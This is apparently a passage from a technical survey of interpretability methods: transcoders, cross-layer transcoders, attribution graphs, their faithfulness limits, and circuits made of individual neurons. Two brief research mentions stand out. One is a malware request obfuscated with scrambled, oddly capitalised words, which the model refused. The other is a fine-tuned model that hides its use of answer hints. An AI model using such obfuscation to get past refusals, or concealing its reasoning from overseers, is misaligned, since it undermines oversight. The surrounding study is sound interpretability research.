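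The gated design helps some of these neurons combine the two numbers. In questions about hours, one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its linear reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Their product is therefore large for 15:00 plus six hours, where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that responds to one number and a linear reading that responds to the other. In plain addition, the gate and linear reading of every neuron both respond to both numbers.

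Using several periods may make the calculation more robust to small errors. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) tested the simpler idea that GPT-J, an older language model, adds numbers along a straight line. A line fitted the model's representations of numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

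In the experiment where Feucht and colleagues measured 86% accuracy, the other 31 MLPs, with about 444,000 neurons in total, were still running. The 86% is therefore not the share of the model's addition that they have explained. Most of the lost accuracy came from problems in which both numbers were large, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods. They also did not study how later layers turn 14 into February, and they examined only one model.

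Studies that cover more of the network find more neurons. In GPT-J, about 700 neurons were needed to reproduce 80% of the direct effect of the 4,587 most important neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B needed about 1% of the neurons in each MLP, or roughly 140 per layer. These counts suggest that the 28 neurons perform one step of a longer calculation, although the counts are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and ways of selecting neurons.

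## Transcoders as sparse replacements for MLPs

In GPT-2 small, reproducing a sharp cutoff between years took one or two hundred neurons from a single MLP. A transcoder describes the same kind of layer with fewer active parts. It is a much wider replacement layer that researchers train to compute the MLP's output from its input, with only a few units active on any token. They then trace circuits through these units instead of the original neurons. The circuits are easier to read, but they are in the transcoder, so researchers have to check separately that the original model works the same way.

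### The equations

Each unit of a transcoder is called a feature. It has an encoder vector $e_i$, which reads from the residual stream, a decoder vector $d_i$, which writes to it, and a bias $b_i$. In the version from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the feature's activation and the transcoder's output are

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + c,$$

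where $c$ is a constant vector. Training minimizes

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term of the loss penalizes differences from the MLP's output. The second penalizes activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A sparse autoencoder has the same equations but reconstructs its own input, so it describes what a vector contains instead of imitating what the MLP does to it.

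### Fixed weights between features

A transcoder is itself an MLP with a ReLU, so no single matrix maps its inputs to its outputs either. Ge and colleagues, who developed transcoders independently in the same year, accepted this limitation to get constant weights between interpretable features.

To see where the constant weights come from, suppose that transcoders have replaced the MLPs in two layers. The earlier one adds $\sum_i f_i d_i$ to the residual stream. A feature $j$ in the later one takes the dot product of the stream with $e_j$, so its pre-activation is

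$$e_j\cdot x + b_j = \sum_i f_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i) + \text{terms from other components}.$$

Feature $i$ therefore contributes $f_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$. The activation $f_i$ depends on the input, but $e_j\cdot d_i$ is a fixed number that a researcher can compute without running the model. If an attention head carries the feature's output from position $s$ to position $t$, the contribution becomes $A_{ts}\,f_i\,(e_j\cdot W_{OV}d_i)$, which is again a fixed weight times quantities that depend on the input. (Layer normalization rescales all these terms by a common factor.)

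For example, in a residual stream of width two, a later feature for semicolons in citations might have encoder vector (1, 2) and bias −3. An earlier semicolon feature with decoder vector (1, 0.5) then has weight 1 + 1 = 2, and an earlier feature for years with decoder vector (−1, 1) has weight −1 + 2 = 1.

| Semicolon activation | Year activation | Pre-activation of the citation feature | Activation |
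|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

The weights 2 and 1 apply to every input, but the citation feature is still nonlinear. Removing either input in the first row turns it off, so only its pre-activation can be split into separate contributions from the two. As with neurons, path expansion stops at each feature and restarts after it.

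With sparse autoencoders before and after the original MLP, every link between their features would still depend on the neurons' multipliers, so the weights would not be fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish-surname feature that activates a later feature on one prompt. Testing that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. With a transcoder, a researcher can look up the weights from both surname features to the later feature.

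Neurons in different layers, like transcoder features, have fixed weights between them, so a transcoder has no algebraic advantage over the MLP it replaces. It is useful because fewer of its units are active at once and people can understand them. Researchers who use transcoders are in effect accepting the nonlinearity and replacing the neurons, which are hard to interpret.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

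Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They swapped each one in for its MLP and measured how much the model's loss rose for a given number of active features. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. But they tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, so the autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage.

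They also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, which is about the same rate.

In a harder test, "Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" tries to work out what a feature does without looking at any text that activates it. In one case, it traces a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small back to first-layer features. Multiplying the encoder vectors of those features by the embedding matrix shows which tokens they respond to. They responded to a semicolon at the current position and, earlier in the text, to an opening parenthesis, surnames and a year. The paper's hypothesis was that the ninth-layer feature detects semicolons in citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed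 this.

Ge and colleagues combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders for the attention layers of GPT-2 small. One circuit tracks whether a token is inside square brackets. In a test string with nested brackets, an early feature for opening brackets supplied 104%, 103% and 314% of the "inside brackets" feature's activation at three successive depths and positions. The highest share came after the inner bracket had closed. The shares exceed 100% because other features, mainly one for closing brackets, reduce the activation.

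Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to the greater-than task, which earlier work had traced to neurons in MLP 10. They kept only the $k$ transcoder features or MLP neurons whose activations varied most across 100 start years, and set the rest to zero. For $k$ below 24, the transcoder features outperformed the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Each important feature responds to start years in a certain range and promotes the years after it.

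This account is simpler than the one based on neurons, but it is approximate. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance. Adding the 24th feature made the score drop sharply, apparently because that feature promotes all years about equally. Dunefsky and colleagues also plotted the results with this feature removed, but they knew to remove it only after seeing the drop.

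### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Neighbouring layers often contain nearly identical features that pass the same information along, which makes circuits long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, addressed this with cross-layer transcoders. A feature still reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder matrix entry for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP in layer $l$ is

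$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k\le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\,f^{k},$$

where $f^k$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $k$. In place of the ReLU, they used a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged.

They use this transcoder to build an attribution graph, which describes how the model arrived at one token on one prompt. The procedure has four main steps:

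1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction, and add back the difference from the true output as a constant. Each such difference is an error node.
3. Hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed. Every feature's pre-activation is now a linear function of the token embeddings, the earlier features and the error nodes.
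4. Draw an edge from each source to each feature or output it affects, then remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $f_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear as separate edges.

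A graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, completes "36+59=". One path computes the last digit, using a feature for sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Other paths estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

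### How much the error nodes hide

With the error nodes included, the graph's outputs match the original model's exactly by construction, like the exact reconstruction of a frozen-gate map, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Running the transcoders without corrections is a better test. In an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder run this way gave the same most likely token as the original model on 50% of prompts.

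*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as about half of the prompts from a large text dataset. But Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measured 98.7% agreement for an open transcoder set on the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters). That test used the study's own prompts about agent memory, so the two figures don't show which transcoders are better.

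Errors in one layer change the input to the next, and they can accumulate. The 18-layer model's transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter in a particular graph. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens. It is usually lower than completeness because influence can't be traced past an error node at any step. If 80% of the input is explained at each of three steps, about 51% is explained from end to end.

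| Graph for "Examiner interviews are available via" | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single example. Removing minor nodes typically shrinks a graph tenfold and reduces completeness by about 20%. Both scores use the absolute size of each edge, so they measure how much influence passes through features, not how much of the final logit a researcher can explain.

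An average can hide a graph that fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, scrambling the letters of some words and capitalizing them oddly. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

### Frozen attention and single prompts

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. The 2021 analysis of induction heads explained that step, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a kind of regression in this respect. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph connects the answer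 "B" to the label on the correct option but does not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress these "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question may therefore require finding out why the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers can add inactive features to the graph by hand, but they first need to suspect that those features matter.

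Each graph is valid for only one prompt. The fixed weights between features should help because they are the same for every prompt, but they proved hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large weights even though they never activate together, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a substantial share of even the largest positive weights connected such pairs.

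Weighting each connection by how strongly its two features activate together removes many meaningless connections, but it also hides inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together. The fixed weights were easier to interpret on the narrow task of two-digit addition, where most connections between active features made sense. Dunefsky and colleagues had also found sensible fixed weights between year-related features, so reading fixed weights may work best when a researcher already knows which features to look at.

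### Skip transcoders and open models

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tests skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{skip}}\,x + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + c.$$

For a given increase in the model's loss, the features of skip transcoders scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders on an automated test of interpretability. The linear path $W_{\text{skip}}$ can capture what a linear surrogate would, which in some MLPs is most of the output's variance, and leave the rest to the features. Path expansion can continue through $W_{\text{skip}}$ because it is linear. However, its contribution bypasses the features, so a low reconstruction error no longer means that interpretable features account for the output.

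Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. Most researchers therefore use transcoders that others have published. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is free software that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B. Transcoders for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters followed. Open cross-layer transcoders also exist for Gemma 3, and Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, applied one to a fine-tuned model that hides its use of answer hints. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is software for training new cross-layer transcoders at scale.

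### The same output by another mechanism

Low error does not guarantee that a transcoder works the way the MLP does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input entry, using one ReLU for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds the same solution. But if about 5% of the training inputs are the same vector $p$, with ones in its first three entries and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder also learns a feature specifically for $p$.

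The sparsity penalty favors this because one feature then replaces three. Suppose the new feature computes $p\cdot\text{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2)$. It is correct on $p$, but the transcoder has memorized an example that the original layer processes like any other. If the first entry rises from 1 to 1.1, the correct output is (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

The two mechanisms have different Jacobians at $p$. In the original, each output depends only on its own input, while the new feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians, whereas Jacobian sparse autoencoders penalize the size of the Jacobian's entries. Olah's penalty removed the memorized feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to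 be desirable in real models, because superposition would add small, meaningless entries to the MLP's Jacobian.

Gated MLPs are another reason to expect a mismatch. Ameisen and colleagues point out that no single feature can detect that two numbers add up to 5 by summing separate contributions from each number. Its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the first two are positive, at least one of the others must be too. A single SwiGLU neuron can separate these sums because it multiplies two projections of its input. Suppose its gate pre-activation is 1 when the first number is 1 and −1 when it is 2, and its linear projection is 1 when the second number is 4 and −1 when it is 3. Its activation is then 0.73 for 1 + 4, 0.27 for 2 + 3, and negative for the other two sums. A ReLU transcoder needs at least two features to detect the same two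 sums, so it must split one multiplication into separate cases, even if its output is perfect.

There is evidence of a mismatch in trained models too. Many features in open transcoders closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the other features generally do not match the MLP's Jacobian and vary more between training runs. They trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using different random starting weights. Features with a close match in another run accounted for 30% of activations in the smallest transcoder and 14% in the largest. Two different sets of features could still validly describe one computation at different levels of detail. But if a circuit is made of features without a close match in another run, there is little reason to think that another transcoder would show the same circuit.

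### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional problem, because an early feature can write the result of a later computation directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to test this. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results:

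$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Here $e$ and $f$ detect the two ways the first pair can differ, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for the second pair. The output $i$ is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, so the resulting circuit has one step instead of the network's two. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps.

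The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. Writing equally strongly to four layers makes this combined vector only $\sqrt4 = 2$ times as long as writing to one, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout.

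Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT License, a common software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features for the word "sell". The verb feature was active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing it changed the prediction to "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb feature in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorization. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer graph might be correct.

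Ameisen and colleagues had already described the same trade-off. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in the first layer. This simplification is useful if the later layers only strengthen the same signal. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph shows the wrong mechanism.

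Other researchers' replies to Lange and colleagues were mixed. One argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and wanted to see the toy network and its replacement disagree on new inputs. Lange and colleagues answered that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as there is more than one way to multiply. They are right, but a disagreement on new inputs would make the practical consequences clearer. Another researcher had tried the fix that Lange and colleagues considered most promising, penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately. On Qwen-3 models, it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

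### Paraphrased prompts

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same features stay active when a sentence is reworded. They replaced one word with a synonym, or had a language model rewrite the whole sentence, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set.

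For transcoders in four models, the average overlap across layers was 0.57 to 0.79 after one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.31 to 0.54 after a full rewrite. With 20 features in each set, that means about 15 to 18 shared features after the synonym change and 9 to 14 after the rewrite. The paper's most dramatic figure, an overlap of 0.05, comes from the worst layer of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2.

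Some change is expected because a synonym is a different token, and features for particular words should respond to it. The original model, GPT-2, may also compute something different, since its top prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. The overlap alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish a bad transcoder from one that accurately describes an unstable model.

Ladner and Althoff's second, more direct test used formal verification software to bound the largest difference between an MLP and its transcoder over a continuous region containing the paraphrases. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Training with such bounds reduced the gap by about 90%, but they report this for a sparse autoencoder, and only two or three of its top 20 features provably remained active. Even a small gap would mean only that the outputs are close, and the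 transcoder could still be a lookup table that produces them by a different mechanism from the MLP's.

### Checking graphs against the original model

Researchers who use attribution graphs generally treat them as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they changed features in both the original model and its linearized replacement, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over several layers, and the size of the predicted effect became especially unreliable.

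Some of these checks are weaker than they look. With attention held fixed, a direct connection between two features almost has to pass, because the experiment applies the same decoder and encoder vectors that define the connection. The experiment is informative about whether later features and the output also change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero to get a clear effect and usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

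Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used more demanding checks on Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant". Across many such prompts, setting these planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, while multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Multiplying random features did not help. Freezing all the other features made the effects much weaker. This supports the pathway in the graph, where the "accountant" features act partly through other features that promote "a" or "an". A change in the output alone could not have confirmed that intermediate step.

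## Individual neurons as the units of a circuit

A transcoder always leaves part of an MLP's output unexplained, and even one that reproduced the output exactly could compute it differently from the MLP. A circuit made of the model's own neurons avoids both problems. Path expansion can be applied to the paths into and out of a neuron, so researchers who can say what each neuron does don't need a linear or sparse substitute for the MLP.

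Elhage and colleagues proposed this approach in their 2021 framework, but they could rarely find neurons they could interpret. Several studies revived it in 2026, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and focusing mostly on its strong activations. They report that many neurons are interpretable.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders had often used the entries of the MLP's output vector as the baseline instead of neuron activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output matrix mixes the activations of 14,336 neurons into 4,096 such entries, and there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything.

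Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit on subject-verb agreement. In one of the benchmark's four sentence types, the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs, mean-ablating every unit outside it.

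Scoring units with integrated gradients gave circuits of neurons that were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Scoring with RelP, which uses a model linearized at each prompt, removed this remaining difference in size. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, and ablating only those neurons did about as much damage as ablating every neuron. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the count of 200 includes a neuron once for each token position where it matters. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

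In each test, Arora and colleagues ablated only the type of unit they were studying, so the embeddings, attention heads and normalization layers all kept running when they studied neurons. The 200 neurons therefore account for the MLPs' part in choosing the verb, but not for how attention carries information about the subject to the end of the sentence. The 2022 study of indirect object identification left all the MLPs running, so its circuit has the opposite gap. The neuron circuit could also omit neurons that the task needs, because mean ablation barely changes a neuron whose activation is similar in every test sentence, such as one that signals that a verb comes next.

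Many of the neurons have a recognisable connection to grammar. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. The important neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the noun's number. Those at the last word before the verb are mostly in the final layers and relate to the verb's number.

Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After they excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced, their method selected 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing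 the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

The 23 neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they were readable. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined what transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. A transcoder feature matches a neuron if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the neuron's two preferred input directions, and its decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the neuron's output vector. This criterion is strict because, in a residual stream of width 2,560, the best match for a random direction among 20,480 other random directions would typically have a cosine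 similarity below 0.1.

They applied it to 13 published transcoders. The table gives the share of active features that match a neuron, averaged over the layers in each half of the model.

| Transcoder | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B, sparser version | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, denser version | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser version | 22% | 53% |
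| Gemma 3 4B, denser version | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |

In seven of the 13, more than half of the active features in the later layers each match a single neuron. These features are a small part of the dictionary but are active much more often than the rest. In the sparser Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they make up 7% of the features in the later layers and 53% of the active ones.

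Shabalin and Piotrowski then measured how well each transcoder's Jacobian aligned with the MLP's, using the cosine similarity between the two flattened matrices. For Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3. The features that match neurons reached the same 0.3 by themselves, while the other features reached about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the same number of the MLP's own neurons generally gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

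The comparison favours features that copy neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. But a feature that merged four neurons with perpendicular weights and equal slopes would still have an alignment of 0.5 with their combined Jacobian. A score of 0.05 therefore suggests that most of the unmatched features are not simple combinations of a few active neurons.

The feature counts that Shabalin and Piotrowski report for one layer of Gemma 3 4B show how much more often the matched features reappear in a second training run:

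| Features in the transcoder | Matched features that reappear | Other features that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Many of the unmatched features in these TopK transcoders had hardly moved from their random starting weights, which would help explain why they differ between runs. JumpReLU transcoders, trained with different code, gave a different result. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared across runs, but only 13,000 matched a neuron. A transcoder can therefore have many stable features that are not neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what these features represent.

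An experiment on addition also gives a mixed result. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons in one MLP carry out much of the addition, and a published transcoder has 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 closely match a neuron's output vector. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore consider the 24 artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, much further than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may matter as backups.

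### Pruned neurons as a replacement for the MLP

An MLP can serve as its own sparse replacement if we keep only its strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept between 32 and 128 per token, out of 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. They measured reconstruction error, which is how far the layer's output is from the original, and KL divergence, which is how far the whole model's next-token probabilities move when every MLP is replaced.

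Pruning alone did badly on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model they compared, but higher reconstruction error. Adding a linear path from the layer's input, as in a skip transcoder, closed at least part of the reconstruction gap but did not improve the predictions further.

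The correction does not make the circuits harder to trace. Multiplying the sum of the neurons' outputs by a matrix is the same as multiplying each neuron's output vector by it, so the replacement still consists of the original neurons with adjusted output vectors. The result suggests that some of what a transcoder reproduces has little effect on the model's predictions. However, the matrix was trained with a penalty on KL divergence, and the transcoders did not get this correction, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the neurons and how much from the extra training.

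Neurons had no clear advantage over transcoders in attribution graphs. At the usual graph sizes, neurons had a smaller share of influence traceable to the input tokens than the published Gemma 3 transcoders, but a larger share than the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

### Neurons with one main job

In an October 2026 essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata gives the most optimistic assessment. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the study's most generous measure.

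Cammarata thinks many neurons look polysemantic because they start with one meaning and gain related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that it depends on what counts as one job and on the threshold below which activations are ignored.

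In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations (7.8%) and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

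To find out what a neuron does, researchers traced, across many inputs, which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped similar traces into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Because they grouped traces by connections rather than topic, inputs about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

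AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A language model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95% of the time.
2. A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
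3. A language model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because the alternative passages were random text. Telling "Colorado" from a random passage requires much less precision than telling it from other western states. The second is more demanding, but it covers only strong activations, so errors in the description at lower activations would not affect the result.

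### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap, in a study for Anthropic's fellowship program, looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron's output promotes the word "John". An automated description based on the inputs did not mention the name.

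The unembedding matrix shows only a neuron's direct effect on the next word. Neurons before the last MLP also act through later layers, so Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that this method averages Jacobians over many token positions to get a single linear map for each layer, so even this neuron-based approach relies on a linear approximation of the layers that follow. Some positions have very noisy gradients that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey get better readings by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that produce poor readings.

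Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

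The 1% figure concerns two contributions at the same time. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, for example through its positive and negative activations. This matters little in a circuit for a single prompt, because each neuron has only one activation, but it matters more for an explanation meant to apply to every prompt.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did.

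### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the pattern in Gemma 3 held in all four families of dense models, meaning those without experts. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

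| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The study also found that the 7.8% in Goodfire's test excludes the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Goodfire left the shared experts untouched, and when their neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

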